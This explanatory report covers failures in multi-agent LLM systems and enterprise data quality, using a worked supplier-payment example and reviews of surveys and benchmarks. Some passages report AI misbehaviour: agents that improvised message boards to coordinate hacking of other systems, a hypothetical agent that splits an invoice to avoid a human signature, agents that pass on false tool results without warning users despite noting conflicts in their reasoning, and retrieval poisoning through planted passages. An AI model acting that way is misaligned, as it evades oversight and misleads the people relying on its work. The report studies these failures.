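| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| An agent's action contradicts its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
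| An agent fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent restarts the conversation inappropriately | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.8% |

Only failures to ask for clarification, use another agent's input or share information, 9.5% in total, clearly concern what one agent tells another. Missing or incorrect checks account for 17.3%. A complete message log would therefore help with fewer of these failures than the group's name suggests.

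*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up paper, examines how errors survive in debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Of 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 94.9% contained a failure to recover from an error and 83.4% contained a failure in reaching agreement, such as settling on an answer too early. The first figure is partly circular, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered.

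Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failed ones and 8% of the successful ones. Kleinman's article, which a Cisco unit sponsored to promote its own tools, reports that all 68 public sessions it covers contained a "cognitive failure". By itself, that is weak evidence about the quality of the work.

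Pitre and colleagues found no significant drop in failures when they increased the team from three agents to seven, and larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Giving agents access to source documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. The debates used open-weight models, several of them small, so the rates may not apply to the best current models.

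In a chain of agents, the outcome depends on what each one does with an error it receives. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models this by measuring each agent's response separately and then combining the responses along the route the information takes. In a very simplified version, if each of *k* later agents independently catches an error with probability *c*, the chance that the error gets through is

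(1 − *c*)ᵏ

Two agents that each catch half of all errors let a quarter through if their misses are independent, but half if they run on the same model and miss exactly the same errors. Shared misses are a concern because Pitre and colleagues found more recovery failures in teams that used a single model than in teams that mixed models.

Repetition can also make an error look well supported. If all three invoice agents log "18,400 euros", the entries may seem to confirm one another, although two agents only copied the figure from the first. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how repeated endorsement can turn an unsupported claim into a false consensus. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking where each claim came from, which would show that the three entries have one source.

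### From laboratory tests to an invoice

There are good reasons to doubt that the garden-furniture company's agents would behave like those at OpenAI. At most 6% of OpenAI's agents used the board, even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to take part. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. An invoice agent, by contrast, normally has a few tools and a short task it can complete.

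OpenAI also argues that its commercial safeguards would have made a large difference. In its preliminary tests, its production software and instructions reduced agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold, and a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion and designed the tests after the event. The safeguards also target hacking, so they would probably not stop a matching agent from passing on a wrong amount.

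The first message boards came from agents trying to get files they lacked, not from hacking tasks. In May, during training, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it could not open. While trying to reach them, it left a file in the shared service. Days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note there asking others to upload it. Broken links and missing files are also common in offices. METR says other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

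Even a few agents can interfere with each other. In a test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model received conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. Behaviour Anthropic had seen in real deployments inspired the test, according to the extract in skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*. Vaid's agents were mostly released models with ordinary instructions, and one accepted cheat was enough to influence them.

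Copying of that kind is most plausible where several agents do the same job and share a history. If one instance of the matching agent splits a 24,000-euro invoice into two payments of 12,000, which avoids the need for a human signature, and the finance system marks both as accepted, other instances that read the history may do the same. Nobody has shown this outside programming tasks, and it could not happen if each instance saw only its own invoice.

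False statements passed on in good faith are the most likely to carry over to enterprise deployments, because they require neither an impossible task nor an unusual model. A fixed workflow can make them worse, because an agent in a sequence often receives only one version of the facts, whereas in a debate another agent may object. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that produced a confident probability because later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

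A small workflow is easy to test. The garden-furniture company could run 20 invoices with known errors through its agents, using a simulated bank, and count how many errors each agent catches. Some of the errors should be detectable only by checking the original invoice or calling the supplier, because reading the agents' messages would not reveal them.

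## What surveys of confidence in data measure

Few researchers have counted the errors in companies' own data. Vendors instead survey managers about how much they trust their data, their agents or their preparations for AI, and answers to all three questions are often cited as evidence of bad data.

### Five faults in a supplier record

Data quality is how far data are accurate, complete, consistent, current and free of duplicates for the use made of them. The garden-furniture company's supplier data could fail on each dimension separately:

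| Dimension | Meaning | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The data match reality | A clerk entered another supplier's bank account by mistake |
| Completeness | Nothing expected is missing | The record has no bank account |
| Consistency | Different systems agree | The purchasing software allows 30 days for payment, the finance system 60 |
| Currency | The data are up to date | The supplier changed banks in the spring and the record has the old account |
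| Uniqueness | Each thing has one record | The supplier has two records with different accounts |

The use matters because an old bank account would not trouble an agent that only sends suppliers order forms.

Drexel LeBow and Precisely's *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026) lists eight dimensions, including validity, which means that data fit the required format. The other supplier's account number in the table is valid in this sense. Software can check for validity, empty fields and most duplicates without looking outside the database. To check whether a record is accurate or up to date, somebody usually has to compare it with a source outside the database. Automatic checks are therefore least likely to find inaccurate or outdated records, the two faults most likely to send 18,400 euros to the wrong account.

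### Confidence in the source data

Precisely, which sells data-quality software, and LeBow, Drexel University's business school, surveyed 505 data and analytics leaders in the second half of 2025. The respondents, 350 of them American, worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees or $250 million in revenue. Of these leaders, 67% reported high trust in the data their organisations use for decisions. On each of the eight dimensions of data quality, between 57% and 67% rated their data as high or very high.

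The Modern Data Company, which sells a data platform, found much lower confidence. Tarre (2026), in *AI agents outpace trust in enterprise data, survey finds*, reports the company's interim findings from more than 540 data leaders and practitioners in 66 countries. Only 8.4% said the data feeding their AI systems were trustworthy enough for production use. Among those already running agents in production, 21.7% were "very confident" of this. If the 8.4% also counts only the most confident answer, the 91.6% who seem to distrust their data would include people who were fairly confident in it.

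The same company helped produce an earlier survey, Modern Data 101's *Modern Data Report 2026*, which also had about 540 respondents and is easy to confuse with the August one. In the earlier survey, 68% of respondents said their data were not trustworthy enough for AI. Up to 32% may therefore have considered their data trustworthy enough, nearly four times the August figure. Enterprise data are very unlikely to have deteriorated that much in a few months, so differences in the wording or answer choices probably explain most of the gap.

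Salesforce instead asked for a quantity in its *State of Data and Analytics* survey of 3,800 analytics and IT decision-makers, conducted in the summer of 2025. Data and analytics leaders estimated, on average, that 26% of their organisations' data was untrustworthy. This figure is a share of data, so it is not comparable with percentages of people. It is also not an error rate, because a manager might distrust a whole database if one record in 50 is wrong and nobody knows which one.

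### What agents can reach

An agent cannot use good data if it lacks access to them. In February and March 2026, MIT Technology Review Insights, the magazine's custom publishing division, surveyed 300 data and technology executives for Google Cloud, which sells data platforms. According to McCauley, in *Scaling AI agents with trustworthy data*, AI had access to an average of 45% of the data at the executives' companies, with industry averages ranging from 33% in financial services to 60% in high tech.

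A low figure can reflect good practice. The payment agent needs supplier records but not personnel files, and McCauley notes that legal restrictions limit access to some data in finance and healthcare. Wider access would not make the data more accurate. If the company gave the payment agent access to ten more databases, the supplier record would still contain the old account number.

Salesforce found that data and analytics leaders considered 19% of their companies' data siloed, inaccessible or otherwise unusable. Seventy percent believed their most valuable insights were in that data, which would be hard to verify without using it.

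### Trust in agents' decisions

McCauley also writes that 51% of the executives trust the accuracy and relevance of their agents' decisions. The question was how accurate and relevant an agent *would be* today if it made decisions with the accessible data. Of the executives, 8% answered "consistently accurate", 43% "mostly accurate" and 38% "moderately accurate". An agent that handled nine out of ten invoices correctly would be mostly accurate, but few finance managers would trust it to make payments. About one in six companies was not yet using agents, so their executives were presumably predicting.

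Forrester Consulting surveyed 409 IT decision-makers for Boomi, which sells software for connecting systems. Boomi (2026) reports that 34% trusted their agents' actions. Boomi's chief executive, Steve Lucas, concluded that "the trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem". The published results do not establish this, since a respondent could distrust an agent because of its model or permissions. Among the quarter of organisations that Forrester rated readiest for agents, 55% had high confidence in them, compared with 22% in the least ready quarter. But the readiness rating included governance, integration and the management of APIs and MCP, so it doesn't isolate data quality.

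News coverage also exaggerated how many of these organisations had agents at work. FutureCIO's *Study finds 86% of enterprises have deployed AI agents* (2026) counts every organisation that had moved beyond the pilot stage. Boomi's *The $2 Million Mistake* (2026) splits that 86% into 28% fully in production and 58% still moving from pilot to production.

In the Salesforce survey, 42% of data and analytics leaders lacked full confidence in the accuracy and relevance of their AI outputs. Salesforce's interpretation is that disconnected, outdated data are the likely reason. But full confidence is a strict standard. Even one inaccurate or misleading output is a good reason to doubt the rest, and 89% of the leaders with AI in production had experienced such outputs.

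Four other surveys, all sponsored by software companies, show how much the wording matters. Lichtenberg (2025) describes a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, conducted for Workato and Amazon Web Services. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a survey of 2,700 decision-makers, conducted for SAS. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 84% of IT Leaders Trust AI Agents* reports a survey of more than 1,000 IT decision-makers. Ynet's *Enterprise AI’s biggest risk isn’t the model — it’s the data*, an opinion piece by a Boomi director, cites another Boomi survey, of 300 data and analytics leaders.

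| Source | What respondents expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg | Full trust in agents to run core business processes autonomously | 6% |
| Boomi | Trust in the actions their agents take | 34% |
| McCauley | Expectation that an agent's decisions would be mostly or consistently accurate | 51% |
| Salesforce | Full confidence in AI outputs | 58% (implied) |
| Semafor | Trust in agentic AI | 66% |
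| Ynet | Trust in their AI systems | 77% |
| SnapLogic | As much trust in AI agents as in humans, or more | 84% |

The surveys behind the 6% to 84% range asked about different kinds of trust and used different samples, so the range does not show disagreement about a single fact. A technology chief could trust agents in general, trust them more than a careless colleague, and still refuse to let them run payroll unsupervised.

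Boomi's second survey also weakens the case that people who distrust their data distrust their agents. In it, 77% of respondents trusted their AI systems, but Ynet reports that fewer than half trusted their organisations' data to be complete. More than a quarter must therefore have trusted the AI without trusting that the data were complete.

### Readiness and obstacles

Of the 505 leaders in the Drexel LeBow and Precisely survey, 88% said their data were ready for AI and 43% named data readiness as a challenge, so at least 31% said both. For infrastructure, the figures were 87% and 42%. Drexel LeBow and Precisely call this a gap between confidence and reality, and describe data readiness as the "most significant barrier" for the 43%.

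That description is too strong. Respondents could choose several challenges from a list of six, and they chose about 2.5 on average (the six percentages add up to 245%). A respondent can reasonably think the company's data are good enough to start with and still expect them to cause difficulties.

Even Precisely's chief data officer, Shuman, misreported the result in *AI Confidence Is High. Readiness Is Not*, which gives 43% as the share of leaders who were confident about data readiness. The actual share was 88%. Stricter wording again produces a much lower figure. Google Cloud cites a 2026 study by Cloudera and Harvard Business Review Analytic Services in which 7% of enterprises said their data were "completely ready" for AI.

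Confluent's *AI ambitions at risk* (2026) has the largest sample on this subject, 4,625 IT leaders at companies with 500 or more employees in 14 countries. All were familiar with data streaming (the continuous delivery of data as events happen), which Confluent sells. Of these leaders, 66% said that uncertainty about the lineage, timeliness and quality of data had been a challenge when they tried to scale AI. They may since have overcome it, and the figure doesn't separate the three problems.

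Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* has a misleading headline about the same survey. The article says that 77% of *organisations* with agents in production reported stalled projects, which doesn't show what share of projects stalled. Data problems were also only one of the causes. Respondents named a lack of skills and organisational readiness (69%) and the unreliability of language models (68%) as obstacles to agents slightly more often than data infrastructure and quality (66%).

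### Whether low confidence means bad data

Suppose two companies each have 10,000 supplier records, of which 500 are wrong. The first company checks its records and corrects 300 of the errors, while the second never checks. When surveyed, the first company's data manager, who has just seen hundreds of errors, may report only moderate trust in the data. The second company's manager may report high trust, even though that company still has 500 wrong records and the first has only 200.

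Some evidence suggests that people who work more closely with data trust it less. Drexel LeBow and Precisely (2024) found that 67% of respondents did not fully trust their organisations' data and 12% considered the data ready for AI. In the next survey, 67% had high trust in their data and 87% or 88% considered it ready (the publication gives both figures). Companies cannot have improved their data that much in a year.

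However, more than half of the respondents to the earlier survey were not managers, while the later survey questioned only leaders. Drexel LeBow and Precisely say that this shift probably accounts for many of the differences. That would make sense if people who work with data every day know more about its faults. But 53% of the earlier responses came from companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, and larger companies may have better data.

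Checking data can also raise confidence, because people who find errors can fix them. A data governance programme sets rules for data and makes people responsible for them. In the later survey, 71% of leaders at companies with such a programme reported high trust in their data, compared with 50% at companies without one. Only about 60 of the 505 companies (12%) lacked a programme, but a difference of 21 percentage points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

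Governance may not have caused the difference. Only 40% of companies with governance but no data strategy reported high trust, compared with 61% of those with a strategy but no governance. The first group was probably very small, perhaps a dozen companies, so the 40% is unreliable. Data leaders may also be judging their own work when they rate data that their programme is meant to improve.

Survey results also depend on what respondents count as governance. Drexel LeBow and Precisely found that 83% of companies had an ongoing governance programme, but only 43% of the data and analytics leaders in the Salesforce survey had established formal governance frameworks and policies.

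None of these surveys compared the answers with an independent check of the data. A low score could therefore come from a company with bad data or from one with an unusually careful data team.

### The 25 "data leaders"

McCauley calls 25 of the 300 companies in the Google Cloud survey "data leaders". All 25 expected an agent's decisions to be mostly or consistently accurate, compared with 22% of the "data laggards". McCauley takes this as a strong sign that reliable AI requires a reliable data foundation.

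The survey defines data leaders as companies whose AI can access more than 70% of their data, and laggards as those whose AI can access 30% or less. It did not measure whether the data were correct. At most, the comparison shows that executives who report more access also expect better decisions.

The same executive estimated both the access and the accuracy, and an optimist would give high figures for both. This is a bigger problem than the small number of leaders, because with 25 positive answers out of 25, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 86% to 100%, far above 22%. Industry may also play a part, since high-tech companies have the widest access and probably more engineers who can make agents work. Or the cause may run the other way, if companies opened more data to their agents after the agents had done well.

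The gap between data leaders and all companies is less consistent in reports of actual success. In customer service, 64% of data leaders reported success with agents, compared with 46% of all companies. In managing IT systems, the figures were 44% and 42%. The 44% represents 11 of the 25 leaders, and the overall rate would predict 10 or 11.

### What audits of records have found

Nagle, Redman and Sammon point out in *Assessing data quality* (2020) that very few studies have examined the actual level of data quality in organisations. They analysed 75 assessments collected over two years. On average, 47% of recently created records had at least one critical error, and only 3% of the assessments reached the acceptable score of 97% error-free records.

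Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 3% of companies have data that passes quality standards tests* reports that managers took their departments' last 100 units of work, chose 10 to 15 critical attributes and worked with their teams to mark obvious errors. Each score therefore describes one department's recent records, not a whole company's data as the headline suggests.

A record counts as wrong if any of its fields is wrong, so 47% of records is a much smaller share of fields. If each record has 12 fields and errors are independent, a field error rate *p* makes the share of faulty records

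1 − (1 − *p*)¹²

which is 47% when *p* is about 5%. To reach the acceptable score, a department would have to get *p* down to about 0.25%. On the other hand, the teams marked only obvious errors. They would have noticed a missing bank account but probably not an outdated one.

Thomas Redman, one of the three researchers, argues in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Seizing Opportunity in Data Quality* that companies must assume their data are bad unless they have hard evidence to the contrary. This is a sensible reason to run a check, but 75 assessments are too few to establish a particular company's error rate.

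Retailers' stock records are easier to audit because people can count what is on the shelves. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% inaccurate. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, found errors in about 65% of records at 11 British supermarkets. When a record was wrong, the shelves typically held about four items more or three fewer than the system showed.

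These rates should not be applied to supplier records. Customers who steal or misplace goods are a major source of stock errors, and Rekik and colleagues count a difference of one item as an error. Rates also vary between retailers. Rekik and colleagues cite earlier research that found errors in between 20% and 70% of stock records.

In the supermarket audit, products on promotion had more accurate records, although they sell faster and one might expect more mistakes. Supply Chain Now's *The Sales You’re Losing to an Inventory Record* suggests that staff check promoted products more often. If so, the data that people inspect most would be among the best a company has, even if those people are the ones who complain about it.

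American law required each federal agency's inspector general to independently audit the agency's spending data. *Federal Spending Transparency* (2022), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reviews 57 of the resulting reports. Inspectors rated overall data quality "excellent" or "higher" in 45 reports and found accuracy errors in monetary data in 37, so at least 25 reports contained both findings. Data can therefore get a good rating despite errors in the fields that matter most to a payment agent. In an earlier round of audits, a "high" quality rating allowed error rates of up to 20%, according to GAO's *Contains a Treasure Trove of Information, But How Reliable Is It?* (2020).

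Inspectors' statistical tests also showed that the data were more complete than they were accurate or timely, as one would expect if missing entries are easier to detect than wrong ones. The ratings seem to have improved since the first round, when most agencies' data were not complete, timely or accurate. But GAO warned that inspectors' methods in that round differed too much to calculate a government-wide error rate.

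A company that audits its own data has to decide what to sample. Suppose the garden-furniture company has 1,000 suppliers, and 100 of them receive 90% of its payments. The bank account is wrong for 1% of these busy suppliers, who complain quickly when money fails to arrive, and for 10% of the others. In all, 91 records are wrong, or 9.1%. But if payments are spread evenly within each group, the share that would go to a wrong account is only

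0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

For the payment agent, the company should therefore sample payments and confirm each account with the supplier, using contact details that don't come from the record itself. If it checked 300 random payments and found six wrong accounts, it would estimate an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

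## How bad data becomes a bad action

An outdated bank account number in a supplier record does no harm until an agent treats it as current and orders a transfer. Some faults are easy to catch before the agent acts, because a field is empty or two records contradict each other. Others look exactly like correct data, and a better model is little help in catching them.

### How company data reach an agent

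A language model has no information about a company's suppliers until software adds it to the model's input. In document search, software splits the company's documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the question into numbers the same way and gives the model the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In a database query, the model writes a request, usually in SQL, and the database returns the matching rows. A tool can also return a finished result, such as an exchange rate or another agent's summary. Some agents can also use notes they saved during earlier tasks.

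| Route | What determines the data the agent gets | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Similarity to the question | An old price list matches as well as the new one |
| Database query | The query the model wrote | The query uses a column that means something else |
| Tool result | The other program | The value has the right form but is wrong |
| Memory | What the agent saved earlier | The fact changed after the agent saved the note |

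### Outdated data that match the question

Similarity to a question doesn't indicate a document's age. Two versions of a supplier's payment terms may differ in a single number, so both match a question about them almost equally well. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *HoH*, using questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The top five search results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%. Giving newer documents more weight cut the figure for outdated answers to 50%, but it also cut the figure for current answers to 70%.

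The outdated passages then misled the models. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly. When Ouyang and colleagues added one outdated passage, accuracy fell to 81%. Listing the newest passage first raised it to 88%, but a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did much better with the oldest passage first. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably read dates better. But the search results don't depend on the language model, so newer models would still receive outdated passages.

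Tool results can also be out of date. *AgentCheck* (2026) asked five agents to find India's current population and gave each a tool result with the 2011 census figure. Three reported the old figure as current, while two noticed the year and returned the latest figure. All five did worst on results that were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, and the best agent handled only 29 of 40 such cases properly.

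*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests models' memory with 400 scenarios in which new information makes an earlier note invalid. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models had particular trouble when a change in one fact should have cast doubt on another. For example, an agent that learns of a supplier's merger may keep using the bank account it remembers. Sinequa, a search vendor, surveyed 740 executives at large companies for *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), and 38% said they struggled with data that doesn't update.

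### Duplicates and conflicting records

If a supplier has two records with different bank accounts, a query may return both, and an agent that takes the first row chooses an account arbitrarily. Duplicates can also distort totals. Suppose a company owes a supplier 10,000 euros on ten invoices. A query that joins the invoices to two copies of the supplier record returns 20 rows that add up to 20,000 euros.

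Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested in *Era by Eon* whether agents can tell which of several records a company relies on. They generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers and simulated its sales, support and planning software. When a question or document stated every rule needed for the answer, and the agents could run code, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. The researchers then added eight questions whose obvious answers were wrong.

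In one question, a customer had received three renewal offers and signed one. Each offer stated how long its price was valid, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. In another question, the planning software contained both an abandoned project and the active project that replaced it. Twelve agents tried each of these two questions three times, and only one of the 72 answers was correct. The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on these questions than on the other six and never declined to answer. They probably stopped looking once they found a plausible record.

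Labels showing which source to trust helped the strongest model. In a third question, two sales systems gave different amounts for the same deal, but a field in one named the other as authoritative. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six attempts, while the other five models together did so in one of 30. Gruenbaum and colleagues tested only eight questions about one company, so they can't say how often such conflicts mislead agents at work. Their results do suggest that a company should write down which record is authoritative.

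An agent could also stop and ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one sound and the other containing a reason not to go ahead. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of reason. For instance, a file might say that a policy was the approved 2024 version while the official register listed 2025. On average, models got both tasks right in only 28% of the conflicting-evidence pairs.

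### Missing values and columns with two meanings

An empty data field is often safer than a wrong one. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if their passages did not contain enough information. When the relevant passages were missing, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name or number. A false passage can appear to contain enough information, so an instruction to abstain when information is insufficient may not prevent a wrong answer.

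Models do not always handle gaps well. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that they often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the passages they were given were incomplete. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents made up a missing value for a tool call when they should have asked for it. Gaps can also be disguised by placeholder entries, such as the "Unknown" and −1 used in the tests in *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025). If a supplier's payment period is stored as −1 days, an agent that takes the value literally will calculate a due date before the invoice date and pay at once.

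An agent can misread a column when departments use the same word differently. Purchasing may call an order "open" until it arrives, while finance calls it open until it is paid for. An agent asked for the value of open orders can then write a query that runs without an error but adds up the wrong ones. The answer looks normal, so the user has little reason to doubt it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives similar examples, such as a clinical query that selects patients by the date of their visit instead of their diagnosis.

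Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, spent about two months studying six companies that were building agents to query their data. They then reproduced the problems they found in 17 public datasets. The same book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another, and a contract's value might appear as "1.5M" in one row and in words in the next. The best of three agents answered 57% of the 104 questions correctly on a single attempt. Ninety percent of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code rather than from selecting the wrong data. The correct values were still in the datasets, so a better agent could have recovered them, whereas no agent can recover the correct bank account from a record that nobody has updated.

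### From an old account to a wrong payment

In the garden-furniture company, the outdated account could lead to a wrong payment like this:

1. In the spring, the supplier writes that it has changed banks. The letter lands in the purchasing department's mailbox, and nobody updates supplier record 0417.
2. Invoice 2291 arrives. It shows the new account, which ends in 8150. The reading agent extracts only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, because the clerk who built it asked for nothing else.
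3. The matching agent compares the amount with the purchase order. They agree, so it tells the payment agent that the invoice is in order.
4. The payment agent requests record 0417 and gets the old account, which ends in 3306. The number has the right length and is in the right field.
5. The bank transfers 18,400 euros. Even a check that the account belongs to the named supplier would succeed, because the supplier has not yet closed it.

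The payment went wrong without anyone making a new mistake that day. The company had the right account number in both the letter and the invoice, but the payment agent received neither and could not have detected the error from the record alone. If the clerk had also set the reading agent to extract the bank account number, the payment agent could have compared it with the number in the record and held the transfer.

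### What agents notice and what they do about it

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares, with one faulty tool call in most runs. When the tool returned an error message, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low, they did so in 58.8%.

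The second figure flatters the agents, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where nothing had gone wrong. If they raised such alarms equally often in the faulty runs, the wrong value itself accounted for detection in only

(58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

of the remaining cases. The same correction gives 88% for error messages. Models that reason at length before acting noticed fewer faults than their simpler siblings, and telling agents to check every result made no difference to detection.

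Agents sometimes use a value even after noticing a fault in it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false results from a web search, another agent and a calculator-like program that runs code. Some of the false search results had once been true, such as the name of a former German chancellor. On average, the agents included plausible false content in their final answers in 68% of the search tasks, 40% of the tasks with another agent and 36% of the calculations. Even when they could answer correctly without the tool, they adopted the false result in 56%, 27% and 34% of cases, respectively.

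Across search and calculation, only 4.2% of the models' answers that contained a false result warned the user. Yet two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in 88% and 96% of the calculations where they gave the false number. Liu and colleagues similarly found that, when the reason to stop came to light during the task, agents had already seen it in 74% of the cases in which they failed to abstain.

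Stronger and newer models handle some of this better. Yang and colleagues found that four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, adopted plausible false search results roughly half the time on a subset of the questions, compared with an average of 68% in the main test. Liu and colleagues report that successive Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining by 13 and 22 percentage points, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks at the expense of abstaining. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the hidden conflicts in the fictional company, answering 18 of 24 correctly, but it failed every attempt at the two hardest questions. The best models therefore find more of the available evidence but still often proceed when they should stop.

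An agent cannot tell that a value is out of date if it never receives the date. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) had agents decide how much stock to order based on a price that was sometimes stale. The price's age was stored in the record's metadata, but the agents saw only the price. Claude Haiku 4.5 turned 60% of the stale prices into materially wrong orders, and Claude Fable 5, which costs about 15 times as much to run, did so with 62%. No agent flagged a problem, which the experiment's design made almost certain. Still, many company agents work under the same conditions, because whoever connected them to a database passed on the values without the dates.

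The simplest remedy in that experiment was a program that checked the age of each record before the agent acted. It caught all the stale prices, while a reviewer that saw only the content caught none. The reviewer did catch every superseded record that appeared beside its replacement, because the two contradicted each other. Neither method caught a changed unit of measurement or a wrong but plausible number.

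Besanson also found that bad data can cause more additional errors in a good agent than in a poor one. In a pilot run, an agent with simple instructions mostly ignored the price and ordered badly with or without a fault, so stale prices did no additional damage. With better instructions, the agent followed the price closely and turned 42% of the stale prices into wrong orders. A company that improves an agent without improving its data may therefore see more errors from the data.

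Bad data is probably more dangerous for payments than the web-search experiments suggest. A model may have learned in training who the chancellor is, which gives it something to compare a search result with, but it has no other record of the supplier's bank account.

### Twenty steps in a row

Longer tasks have more places to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. A check that repairs a share *r* of the errors raises this to

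(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ

For a task of 20 steps:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 95%, and a check repairs four errors in five | 82% |

In the last row, the check cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, so it helps more than using a model with a 2% error rate and no check.

Multiplying the probabilities predicts accuracy well when the faults are separate. Yang and colleagues tested agents that had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation, with both tools returning false results. In one of the two tool combinations, the agents adopted the false fact 49% of the time and the false calculation 55% of the time. Their chances of resisting each were therefore 51% and 45%, which multiply to a predicted accuracy of 23%. Measured accuracy in the two combinations was between 20% and 26%, down from more than 98% when the tools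 returned correct results.

Steps in a company's workflow usually share data, and when they do, their errors are not independent. Suppose again that each of 20 steps is right in 95% of tasks. If all the errors come from one bad record that spoils every step of the same 5% of tasks, 95% of tasks succeed. If instead every task fails at exactly one step, none succeeds. A 95% success rate at each step is therefore compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 95%. Errors also carry over into later steps, as they do between agents, so a step that is right 95% of the time with good input may be wrong nearly every time with bad input.

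Shared data do the most damage to the third row of the table, because a check that reads the same faulty record will confirm it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested agents on questions about small tables, falsifying what the tools returned but leaving the tables intact. Some of the false results swapped two labels or gave an outdated explanation of a column. Success rates fell from 92–99% to 59–67%, depending on the software around the model. Retrying the task helped a lot when only the first result was false, since the second attempt could read clean data, but when later results could be false too, agents sometimes checked their answer and still gave the wrong one.

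For the invoice agents, checking record 0417 ten more times would therefore be less useful than checking the account number on the invoice once. If 2% of payments involve an outdated account, as in the earlier audit example, an agent that performs every step perfectly will still send 2% of its payments to the wrong account.

### Errors that agents write back

Agents also write to the records they use. Suppose that after the transfer, the payment agent enters "paid to account ending in 3306" in the payment history and sets the supplier record's "last confirmed" date to today. The next time an agent opens the record, the old account looks recently confirmed. A program that checks the age of records, like the one that caught the stale prices, would accept the record.

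The problem gets worse when other agents copy the wrong number. One may repeat it in a monthly summary, and a third agent may save it in its memory. If that agent later compares all its sources, it will find 3306 in the supplier record, the payment history, the summary and its own notes, and 8150 only in the letter and on the invoice. The four wrong entries outnumber the two right ones, although all four come from the same mistake. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) had several models debate which of their documents to believe. This helped, but a substantial gap remained, especially when correct and false documents were more unevenly balanced.

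Agents should not be able to renew a record's "last confirmed" date, because an agent can use a record without confirming it. The provenance labels suggested earlier for shared files would also let later agents count the four entries as one source. Besanson goes further and bars the checking program from changing original records at all. The program saves any replacement for a bad value in a separate store.

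If an agent reads documents or messages that outsiders can influence, an attacker can exploit the same route by planting false data in them, without access to the agent itself. In an earlier experiment that Setiawan cites, five planted passages per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. For payments, having someone confirm a change of bank details with the supplier, using contact details the company already had, works here as it does against fraud by letter or email.

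### Tracing a value to its source

Once somebody has corrected the supplier record to 8150, the transfer to 3306 looks like the model's mistake, as the trace example showed. In fact, three different faults could have led to it:

| Supplier record at the time | What the agent received | Account in the transfer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3306 | 3306 | 3306 | Nobody had updated the record |
| 8150 | 3306 | 3306 | The agent received an old copy |
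| 8150 | 8150 | 3306 | The model changed the number |

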